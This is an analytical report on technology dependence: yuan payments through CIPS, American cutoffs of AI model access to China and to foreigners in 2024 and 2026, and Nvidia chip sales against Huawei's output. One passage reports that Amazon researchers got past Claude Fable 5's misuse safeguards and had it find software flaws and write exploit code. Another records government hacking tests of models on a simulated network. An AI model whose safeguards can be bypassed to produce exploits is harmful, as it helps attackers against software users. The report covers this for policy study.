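Oil could explain only a small part of the roughly 300 billion yuan rise in CIPS's daily average. About 20 million barrels a day passed through the strait before the war. If buyers had paid for all that oil in yuan at $100 a barrel, the total would have been $2 billion a day, or roughly 14 billion yuan.

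Greene thinks financial transactions probably caused some of the increase. Hong Kong's dollar payment system also grew by 31 per cent from February to March, and its euro system by 26 per cent, which suggests that markets were unusually busy in every currency. The Lunar New Year holiday may also have lowered February's figure. CIPS's daily average was only 20 per cent higher than in March 2025.

The surge ended in May, when the daily average fell to 673.9 billion yuan. It recovered to 827.9 billion in June, when China's stock market was busy. 2026 has still been the busiest year in CIPS's history, but the war's lasting contribution to that growth is unclear.

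### What limits payments in yuan

A company that accepts yuan has to find a use for them. It can buy Chinese goods, but China's capital controls, which restrict the movement of money in and out of the country, limit what foreigners can invest in. In mid-2025 foreigners held about $1 trillion of mainland bonds and shares, compared with nearly $34 trillion of American shares and long-term debt, according to Greene. Zhou Xiaochuan, who headed China's central bank when it built CIPS, says foreign companies avoid holding yuan for long and buy them shortly before they have to pay.

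Institutions mostly buy yuan with dollars. In 2025 the dollar was the other currency in 96 per cent of yuan trades between institutions, up from 94 per cent in 2022. A payer may therefore need the dollar system to get yuan, even if the payment then goes through CIPS without touching an American bank.

Yuan are also hard to earn. García Herrero explains that China sells more to the world than it buys, and its government doesn't let investment flow out freely enough to make up the difference. Even Russian banks, which have few other currencies to turn to, were short of yuan in March 2026.

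CIPS can't settle debts in dollars or euros, so it is also limited by the yuan's small share of world trade. The yuan now pays for close to 30 per cent of China's trade in goods, up from 12 or 13 per cent in 2018. But it accounts for less than 2 per cent of exports worldwide, according to a European Central Bank article cited by BOFIT, while the dollar and the euro each have about 40 per cent. A Brazilian company that sells to a Kenyan one has little reason to ask for payment in yuan.

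Joining CIPS also gives China some of the power that other states fear the United States holds over them. China can monitor the system's payments and could exclude a bank from it. In 2023 Indian authorities reportedly discouraged the use of the yuan, and Greene suggests that China's growing use of economic pressure could lead other governments to do the same.

CIPS doesn't protect banks from the threat of American sanctions, which also discouraged foreign banks from joining SPFS. A direct participant such as Citibank must follow American law whichever system it uses, and large Chinese banks could lose their dollar business if sanctioned.

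Chinese buyers pay for Iranian oil mainly in yuan, often through mid-sized banks with few links to the dollar system, because American sanctions discourage larger banks from handling the payments directly. Iran can spend the yuan in China, but it also wants money it can use elsewhere. Firms linked to Iran have therefore secretly converted yuan into dollars and euros, at a reported cost of as much as 30 to 50 per cent of the oil's market price.

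## Access to American AI models withdrawn in 2024 and 2026

Users have been cut off from AI models much more recently than from payment networks. In July 2024 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, blocked developers in China, which already had a large AI industry, from using its models. In June 2026 the US government barred all foreigners from the two newest models of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, then withdrew the order 18 days later. The order caused the most alarm among American allies, few of which had a developer that could replace the lost models.

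### OpenAI's block on China

OpenAI had never officially offered its service in China. According to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI's ban on Chinese access to ChatGPT to spur growth* (2024), the company's list of 188 supported countries and regions left China out, and the Chinese authorities had also cracked down on foreign AI services. Chinese developers still used OpenAI's models through its API, and many hid their location with a virtual private network (VPN). Some companies reportedly packaged the models as their own products.

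In late June 2024 OpenAI emailed developers to say that from 9 July it would block API traffic from unsupported regions. Chinese companies immediately began competing for the customers who would lose access. Alibaba offered help with moving and 22 million free tokens, the units of text that developers pay for when they use a model (Dou, *Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush to Fill Gap*, 2024). Zhipu AI announced a "special house-moving plan", and Baidu, iFlytek, Moonshot and others offered discounts. Baichuan, a start-up, said switching could take as little as five minutes.

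Baichuan was advertising, but its promise is plausible for a simple product, because the developer mainly has to send requests to a different address and check that the answers are good enough.

The block was also incomplete. Microsoft sold OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, and said it would keep serving eligible customers in China from data centres outside China. Global Times' *OpenAI's cut of China's access to its API service* (2024), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, quoted industry insiders who thought most companies would suffer little because they could buy from Microsoft or switch to a Chinese model.

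### Whether Chinese developers gained

Zhou Hongyi, head of the security company Qihoo 360, which had a model to sell, predicted that the block would "only accelerate" the growth of Chinese models. Qihoo 360's shares rose 6.9 per cent that day, and iFlytek's rose 7.8 per cent. Investors evidently expected some Chinese companies to gain, but a one-day rise in two share prices doesn't show that the companies did.

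Chinese developers had made much of their progress before the block. Alibaba launched its first large language model in April 2023. Regulators had approved 117 models for public release by March 2024, and China had more than 200 by June. By then a price war had begun, and Baidu was giving away its less powerful models. At the end of June, days after the block was announced, iFlytek released a model that it said matched GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had released the previous November. Given that timing, iFlytek's model can't have been developed in response to the block.

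Some of the developers who spoke to the Global Times expected the block to do little harm but still make Chinese companies work harder. Both could be true if the block served mainly as a warning. But if most users could keep their access through Microsoft, few had to switch to a Chinese supplier, and those suppliers probably gained little revenue.

In 2025 the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the unavailability of ChatGPT and other OpenAI products had spurred the growth of Chinese models. This may be right, but the claim covers the whole period since ChatGPT appeared, and Beijing's own restrictions also kept foreign products out. The migration offers from Chinese companies show only that they wanted the customers. Evidence that the 2024 block had a lasting effect would have to include how much business moved to these companies that summer and how fast they had been growing before.

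Zhipu, the first company to court OpenAI's users, later changed its strategy for a different reason. In 2024 it still kept the weights of its main model private. The success of R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released with its weights, then persuaded Zhipu's leaders to publish theirs too, according to a Zhipu director cited in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026).

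### Anthropic's rule on Chinese ownership

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also excluded China from its service, but Chinese companies got round this through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025 the company extended the ban to any organisation more than half owned by companies based in a region Anthropic does not serve, wherever the organisation operates. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives two main reasons: Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and they could use Claude to improve their own models, for example by distillation.

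The rule could affect hundreds of millions in revenue, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025), so Chinese-owned companies had presumably been using Claude heavily. In July 2026, Chang's *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (2026) described reports that Ant Group and ByteDance had reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services.

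The restrictions of 2024 and 2025 made Chinese companies' access to American models less reliable but did not end it. This gave the companies a reason to prepare for losing access while they still had it.

### Why an order about foreigners stopped access for everyone

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable, the version for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

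The US government learned of Amazon's report and sent Anthropic an order at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern. The order was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to require a particular company to get a licence for certain exports, without issuing a general rule. Anthropic would need a licence before giving any foreigner access to either model. American export law also covers the release of controlled technology to foreigners inside the United States, so the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees.

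The Commerce Department gave two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence for exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

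Mayer Brown found several parts of the order new:

- The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.
- In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software on a remote computer was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power.
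- It had never used a rule about particular countries' intelligence services to require licences for every foreigner in the world.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Providers can usually estimate a user's location, but that would not have been enough, because the order covered foreigners in the United States as well as abroad.

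Anthropic later tested whether the bypass had given users anything unusual. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but if it is right, the order did not keep that particular ability from foreigners, who could already get it from a Chinese company.

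Observers disagreed about the motive for the order. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some people saw it as punishment for Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon over the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) suggests that the government may have wanted to keep Fable from everyone, including Americans, and used export controls to do so. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, calls the order a knee-jerk reaction rather than an attempt to coerce allies.

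Whichever of these accounts is right, foreign users lost access because of a problem between the American government and an American company. Iran and Russia could at least have tried to avoid sanctions by changing their policies, but Britain and France had done nothing to cause the order, so they had no obvious way to prevent another.

### The terms on which access returned

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick first relaxed the order for Americans. On 26 June he let selected organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos again. The organisations included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

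The US lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models with conditions, according to a letter seen by Reuters (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said his department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

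Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government early access to some future models for testing, and computing power for its research.

These terms reassured the American government but gave foreign users no guarantee. The United States made no commitment on AI comparable to its 2007 decision to buy GPS satellites without Selective Availability. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, so switching from Anthropic to another American company would not have removed the risk of losing access.

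### What Europe said and what it paid for

*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) records strong reactions from European politicians. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said that Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government could switch off overnight. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called for more European computing power and research on frontier models.

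The immediate harm was probably small. Fable had been available for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it. AI Frontiers noted that Europeans could still use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it described as comparable, and models with published weights that were only months behind. It argued that a lasting loss would matter much more, especially for defence against cyberattacks.

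The European Commission had published its main plan, the technological sovereignty package, on 3 June, nine days before the order. The package aims for €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software, but the Commission had not confirmed how to finance it. Only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard. The economist Cristina Caffarra called the package "very feeble".

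In November the Commission announced a target of €50 billion for a new fund to invest in technologies including AI and quantum computing. Gupta (2026), in *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum*, notes that the proposed law sets no fixed budget, and that the Commission hopes for six euros of private money for every public one. The public share would therefore be

€50 billion / (1 + 6) = €7.1 billion

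For comparison, AI Frontiers expected the American company Meta to spend $125 billion on capital investment in 2026 alone, and thought Meta's models still fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The night after the Commission gave its target, the EU's 27 governments failed to agree on the budget that is supposed to supply much of the public money.

Gupta finds that the EU tends to deliver when it buys something itself, as it did with supercomputers, and to miss its targets when it relies on private investors. The EU directly managed only about 5 per cent of the money planned under its 2022 Chips Act. The Act was meant to give Europe 20 per cent of the world chip market by 2030, but the Commission has forecast 11.7 per cent. Galileo fits this pattern, since it survived the loss of its private investors only because the EU paid for the satellites itself.

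European officials also tried to make their access to American AI more secure. In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, went to Washington to sign and mainly asked for guaranteed access to advanced American chips and models. Reiners reports that Viola got no guarantee, not even an informal one. G7 leaders discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", but Reiners says American controls on frontier models have only tightened since.

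The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Mythos 5 by September, three months after the first partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). This helps ENISA find weaknesses in European systems, but it leaves Europe just as dependent on Washington and Anthropic.

Reiners argues that the United States could calm European fears by guaranteeing access, much as RAND's analysts advised for GPS in 1995. Such a guarantee would be harder to give for AI, because the American government would be promising access to future models before knowing what they could do.

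### China's limits on American and Chinese models

According to *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026), China had not approved any American models for domestic use, but its authorities had tacitly let researchers and companies access them through overseas proxies. The authorities became less tolerant in July 2026, partly because of Anthropic's attempts to enforce its own ban.

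Versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, released between April and June could send information about a user's location and identity to remote servers. Anthropic said it had added the code to detect banned users, unauthorised resellers and attempts to copy Claude's abilities. Alibaba responded by banning its employees from using the tool (Hale, *Alibaba is banning its workers from using Claude Code*, 2026). On 8 July a platform run by China's industry ministry warned of a security backdoor, a description that Anthropic disputes.

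MacCarthy writes that the authorities told Chinese users to uninstall and avoid Anthropic's models. But eWeek's *China’s Claude Code Backdoor Warning Deepens Enterprise AI Security Divide* reports that the public warning only advised users to remove the affected versions or update to a newer one. Officials may have given stricter instructions in private. Their stated objection was to surveillance, not the risk of a cutoff.

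Beijing was also considering limits on foreigners' access to Chinese models. Officials discussed the idea with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in June and early July, partly because of concern about American models such as Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Mythos's hacking ability would have worried Chinese officials even if Washington had never restricted the model, and Anthropic had shown an earlier version to selected users months before the American order.

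On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. It would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the controls would apply when models containing restricted technology are deployed abroad, but not when they are accessed through an API.

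The Chinese draft is almost the reverse of the American order, which treated remote access as an export. The draft would let foreigners keep using a restricted model on servers in China, but might stop them from running the latest models on their own computers, which is safer for a country that fears a cutoff. Published weights helped limit the harm to Europe in June, but they would become less useful as a fallback if Chinese companies stopped releasing new ones.

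So far China has applied its controls lightly. Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July, after the talks became public. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed a new registration process in October that allows them to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

Chinese legal scholars cited by Cheung and Wang make a similar argument about dependence within China. Switching from a foreign hosted model to a Chinese one keeps data in the country and lets the government supervise the provider, but government offices, banks and the armed forces still need to hold the weights themselves so that they can work offline and no provider can cut them off. This gives Beijing a reason to keep weights available at home even if it restricts them abroad.

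### Other causes and too little time

Europe had several reasons to want its new fund, and the American order five months earlier was only one of them. European governments had also faced unexpected American tariffs and a demand that Denmark give up Greenland. Some had begun moving public offices off Microsoft's systems before June. The order may have won votes for the fund, or the Commission might have proposed it anyway.

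Six months is also too short to judge the effect on what Europe builds. Galileo took three years to go from proposal to approval, so a large European response could still come. If it doesn't, that won't prove cutoffs have little effect, because this one lasted less than three weeks and Europeans had other models to use. A longer cutoff covering every American developer would be a much harder test.

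OpenAI's block lasted, but its effect is hard to separate from that of American controls on AI chips, which began in October 2022. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power and that this put it two years behind. Chinese companies had a stronger reason to become self-reliant in chips than in models, because they struggled to replace American chips but had many domestic suppliers of models and could often still use American ones.

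European officials may one day trace a home-grown frontier model to the June 2026 cutoff, much as a retired Chinese officer traced BeiDou to missiles lost in 1996. Their claim would be easier to check than his, because nobody disputes that the cutoff happened and historians can compare the EU's budgets and proposals from before and after 12 June.

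## American AI chips offered to China

China can replace American AI models more easily than the chips that train and run them. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, but in 2025 it agreed to let the American company Nvidia sell weaker or older ones there. Officials hoped, among other things, that a steady supply would keep Chinese developers from switching to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. This is the closest recent test of whether a rival stays dependent on a technology it can buy.

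### Whether Nvidia's sales would hold Huawei back

In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the United States should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, but withhold the best chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has warned that export controls encourage Chinese alternatives that could compete with his company, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). Graylin, a technology executive who worked in China for decades, agrees, writing in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that denying China the chips will only speed up its search for substitutes.

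The argument depends heavily on software. Developers program Nvidia's chips with a set of tools called CUDA, and a team that moves to Huawei has to adapt its programs to a less mature set called CANN. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and prone to bugs. Such software improves when many people use it, report faults and write tools for it. If Chinese developers stay with Nvidia, Huawei has fewer of these users and less money to design its next chip.

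Opponents replied that the chips would strengthen Chinese AI and that Beijing would replace them anyway. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

Nvidia's sales also take fewer customers from Huawei than Lutnick's argument implies. Huawei can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so when one company buys from Nvidia, another can buy the Huawei chips the first would have bought. Nvidia's sales could still slow improvements to Huawei's software, and Huawei would lose customers to Nvidia if its output ever caught up with demand.

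Washington had another reason to sell besides keeping China dependent. Lutnick said the United States had to resume chip sales to get China to restart shipments of vital industrial materials, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. The United States was therefore making the offer partly because it depended on China for those materials.

### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the first of these chips, the H20, to stay within the American export limits. It had about 15 per cent of the computing speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, but its fast memory made it useful for running trained models. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the Trump administration stopped H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed the decision about three months later. In August the government arranged to take 15 per cent of the revenue from these exports.

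In December 2025, after a summit with President Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. This was a much bigger concession, because the H200 computes nearly seven times as fast as the H20 and is well suited to training. Nvidia's two newer generations, Blackwell and Rubin, remained off limits.

In January 2026, the Commerce Department began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case, subject to security conditions. The chips are made in Taiwan, and under the arrangement they had to enter the United States, where a 25 per cent tariff applied, before going on to China. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

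Almost none of the chips reached China for months. Lutnick told the Senate in April that China had not yet bought any, according to *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony given a week later, on 30 April, to a commission that advises Congress. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

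American conditions had complicated the approvals, but Kessler pressed his staff to clear the sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. By then the main obstacle was Beijing's requirement that Chinese companies get its permission too.

The first H200 deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company had an American licence for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Most were supposed to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware).

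On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. She added that it was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume, but did not explain why.

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many H200s China has. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, says that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, and that some 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong. The larger figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. In late 2025 an eight-chip H200 server cost about 2 million yuan on the mainland, or roughly $36,000 per chip. At that price, Nvidia's $2.4 billion would cover

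$2.4 billion / $36,000 = about 67,000 chips

That fits the deliveries to the internet companies, but 600,000 chips would have cost more than $20 billion. Nvidia may not yet have counted the chips in Hong Kong as sales, or the two people who gave Reuters the figure may have overstated it.

### Beijing's response

China started discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip soon after the United States allowed its sale again. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained a backdoor that would let someone track it or switch it off. Nvidia said it did not. The question was reasonable, because American legislators had proposed that exported chips report their location.

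Officials then urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, and in September they told the largest ones to stop ordering another reduced-performance Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. The Financial Times reported that some Chinese leaders had found Lutnick's remark about addiction insulting. By saying openly that the sales were meant to keep China dependent, he had given Beijing another reason to refuse them. In November 2025 Nvidia told investors that large orders for the H20 had not materialised.

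The Chinese government also created demand for domestic chips. That November, Reuters reported that the government had barred foreign AI chips from new state-funded data centres. Some local governments cut electricity bills for data centres that used Chinese chips.

In 2026 Beijing became a little more flexible. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, according to a July report in The Information that Reuters later cited. The total might be under 200,000 chips, and officials wanted the companies to give priority to Chinese chips for inference (running finished models). China was using American chips for training, where they were hardest to replace, while reserving a market for its own.

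Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Chinese leaders may fear relying on technology that a foreign government could cut off in a crisis. He says their apparent policy is to build up domestic suppliers even if that means near-term shortages. The United States gave them good reason to fear such a cutoff. Between April 2025 and November 2026, it stopped sales of one chip to China, allowed them again, approved a better chip and then tightened its rules again.

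Chinese companies behaved much more as Lutnick had predicted, and still wanted to rely on Nvidia. By the end of October 2026 the price of an H200 server on the mainland had tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered over three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that American rules allow. The combined list price of those cards was above $35 billion.

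Americans who made this argument therefore judged the buyers fairly well but underestimated their government. Similarly, in Europe, companies were content with free GPS while governments paid for Galileo. China's government had more control than European governments over what companies used, because it could hold up imports.

The H20 and H200 offers are an imperfect test of whether early and reliable supply would have kept China dependent, because China had already experienced several cutoffs and was years into building an alternative when Washington made them. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, and in 2020 the United States cut Huawei off from the Taiwanese factory that made its best chips.

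### How far Huawei is behind

Huawei's chips, called Ascend, still fall far short of replacing Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates what each company will produce in 2026, using the H100 as a common unit:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Average computing power per chip, in H100s | 0.59 | 3.9 |
| Total computing power, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |

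Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and each is on average nearly seven times as powerful. The two advantages multiply:

(5.9 / 1.5) × (3.9 / 0.59) = 26

Huawei therefore produces just under 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. These figures come from the chips' specifications, and Huawei's weaker software probably widens the gap in practice. Huawei partly compensates by connecting more chips into one system. A machine it introduced in 2025 has 384, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia one.

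The figures also show how much computing power Beijing gave up by refusing American chips. An H200 has about the same computing power as an H100, though more memory. If 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, they had about two-thirds of the computing power of all the chips Huawei would make in 2026.

Huawei also relies on foreign parts, as Russia and India did for their navigation satellites. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor that supplies it with data. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips contain foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or obtained through smuggling. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until the end of 2028. Epoch AI expects Chinese memory production to grow after that, but thinks Huawei's chips will remain three to four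 years behind until at least 2030.

The gap is also visible in data centres. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. In November 2026 the group put this at only about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies

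81,000 / 0.07 = about 1.2 million H100s

for Colossus 2. The comparison covers just two sites, and China's total also includes the Nvidia chips that its companies have bought, smuggled or rented.

Huawei has made more progress with inference, which means running trained models, than with training. Training a frontier model requires tens of thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so slow connections and unreliable software waste much of their computing power. Inference splits more easily into separate jobs. SemiAnalysis reported earlier that DeepSeek had delayed its next model by trying to train it on Huawei chips, and that it still ran its models mostly on Western hardware. But Chinese chips have started to run popular models, according to *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, an article by Hugging Face, whose website developers use to share AI models.

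Training on Chinese chips is becoming possible too. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. Epoch AI expects that for at least the next few years, Chinese developers will still prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them, but thinks they could use Chinese ones at a higher cost. China's dependence on Nvidia is therefore weakening first in inference, where Beijing has pushed hardest for domestic chips.

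### What Washington can still withdraw

A provider can close an API account and end the user's access immediately, as the cutoffs of 2024 and 2026 showed, but a buyer of chips can keep using them for years after the seller stops supplying more. An export ban therefore hurts more gradually, as the buyer's needs grow and its chips age. Nvidia also can't see what its customers compute on chips they own.

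A remote off switch would change this, which is why the Chinese regulator's question about backdoors mattered. The switch would make the sale safer for the United States, which could disable the chips in a crisis. But it would also make the chips as risky for China as an API account, so Beijing would have even more reason to refuse them.

Chips also help a rival build AI models more directly than API access does. Even a developer who uses distillation needs chips for training. H200 sales could therefore slow China's chip industry while speeding up its AI development. Lutnick was concerned with Huawei's market, and the Council on Foreign Relations was concerned with the power of Chinese AI, so both could be right about the effects of selling.

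Renting chips in another country gives the user most of the benefits of owning them, but much less security. Chinese companies have rented chips on a large scale in Southeast Asia. "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it," the investor Stephen Wu told AFP, according to China Money Network. A customer in Shenzhen could therefore legally log in to Nvidia chips in Malaysia.

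The United States moved to close this route on 16 November 2026, as Trump left for a meeting with Xi. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department was under pressure over chip smuggling. The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Most buyers in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences too.

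The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions" (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The following week the department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American officials suspect of giving Chinese companies access to Nvidia's best chips (van Leeuwen, *Huang ist zurück bei Nvidia*, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Chinese companies that rent chips abroad could therefore lose access to them from 17 February 2027, while the H200s already on the mainland will keep working.

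## Whether offering a rival AI access would delay or accelerate its own models

Chinese companies already use some American AI models through overseas subsidiaries, resellers and disguised locations, but they can lose access at any time. Suppose the United States offered access openly instead. American developers would serve approved Chinese companies and government agencies through an API, without handing over the weights. They would cap requests, refuse to help with subjects such as cyberattacks, and record what each customer asked. An agreement would set out when they could withdraw access and how much notice they had to give.

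Few writers recommend offering a rival access to AI. Goldstein and Salib (2025) come closest in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*. They point out that copying a model costs almost nothing, so the leader in a race for military dominance could end it by sharing its model with the country behind. But they call a mutual promise to share frontier models naive, because either country could secretly develop a better model and hand over an inferior one, and they recommend a joint laboratory instead.

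Other proposals are aimed mostly at countries outside the race. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an international body that would buy or develop models and distribute them to its members. It speculates that this might also moderate a race by reducing what a state loses when it falls behind. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats shared technology as a way to persuade states behind the frontier to sign a safety treaty.

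Even advocates of exporting American AI usually exclude rivals. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, wants the rest of the world to depend on American models, but accepts that the United States may deny advanced capabilities to strategic rivals. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* recommends cutting off Chinese developers' routes to American chips and stopping them from distilling American models. On the Chinese side, Xiao, in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, argues for openness more generally, warning that security barriers could stifle AI development worldwide.

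### How far behind China is

The offer's value to China depends on how much better American models are than its own. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the gap at about three months on 3 December 2026. It measures the time since a public closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score on an index of test results. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before 3 December. The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day each day since because no open model has overtaken Kimi.

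Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. Lohn said in April that Chinese models tended to be about half a year behind, and another article in Just Security gives an average of about seven months since 2023. These figures cover different periods, so the gap may have narrowed, but it could widen again. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months. *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* (VnExpress, 2026) reported new tests suggesting that Chinese open models are weaker than earlier estimates implied.

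All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that American developers may have reached Kimi's score earlier with such models. Chinese companies may also be holding back better models.

The gap also depends on the task. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in July British and American government testers found Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, well behind the leading American models in hacking. On a simulated company network that took 32 steps to break into fully, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the American models reached 28.5. An offer that excluded help with cyberattacks would therefore leave out a field in which China had a lot to gain.

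### How access could delay a rival

Access could slow a rival by taking customers from its own developers, who need revenue to pay for their next models. Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, the same as OpenAI charges for GPT-6.1 Sol (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot's API revenue has reportedly tripled since it released Kimi K3 (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). If Chinese customers could legally choose between American and Chinese models at similar prices, Moonshot would lose some of that revenue or have to cut its prices.

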